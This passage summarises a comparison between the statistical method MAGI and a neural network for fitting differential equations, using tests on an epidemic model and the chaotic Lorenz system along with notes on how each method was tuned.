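The first test used a standard epidemic model, in which people move from susceptible to exposed, infectious and recovered. Wu and colleagues simulated 100 datasets from the early part of an outbreak, each with 41 observation times and 15% noise. When the data covered all the groups, the two methods reconstructed the observed period about equally well, apart from occasional failures by the network. MAGI was clearly better at forecasting the rest of the outbreak. When the data left out exposed people, as real data usually do, MAGI also estimated that hidden group better.

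The second test used the Lorenz equations, a chaotic system in which tiny differences grow quickly. MAGI reconstructed the paths more accurately than any version of the network, though some versions estimated one of the three parameters better. In a separate forecasting test with almost no noise, many of the network's forecasts diverged or became constant. Some constant paths satisfy the Lorenz equations exactly, so the first part of the network's objective doesn't penalise them.

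The network had a generous advantage in tuning. Wu and colleagues tried 40 configurations, used the true answers to choose the best one for each of five values of λ, and reported those. MAGI set its parameters automatically, except for the hidden group in the epidemic, where the researchers chose them by hand. Both methods had the correct equations, which stayed the same throughout. The results therefore favour the statistical method for noisy, sparse data and for forecasts beyond the observed period, but they don't show how either method would perform if the equations changed.
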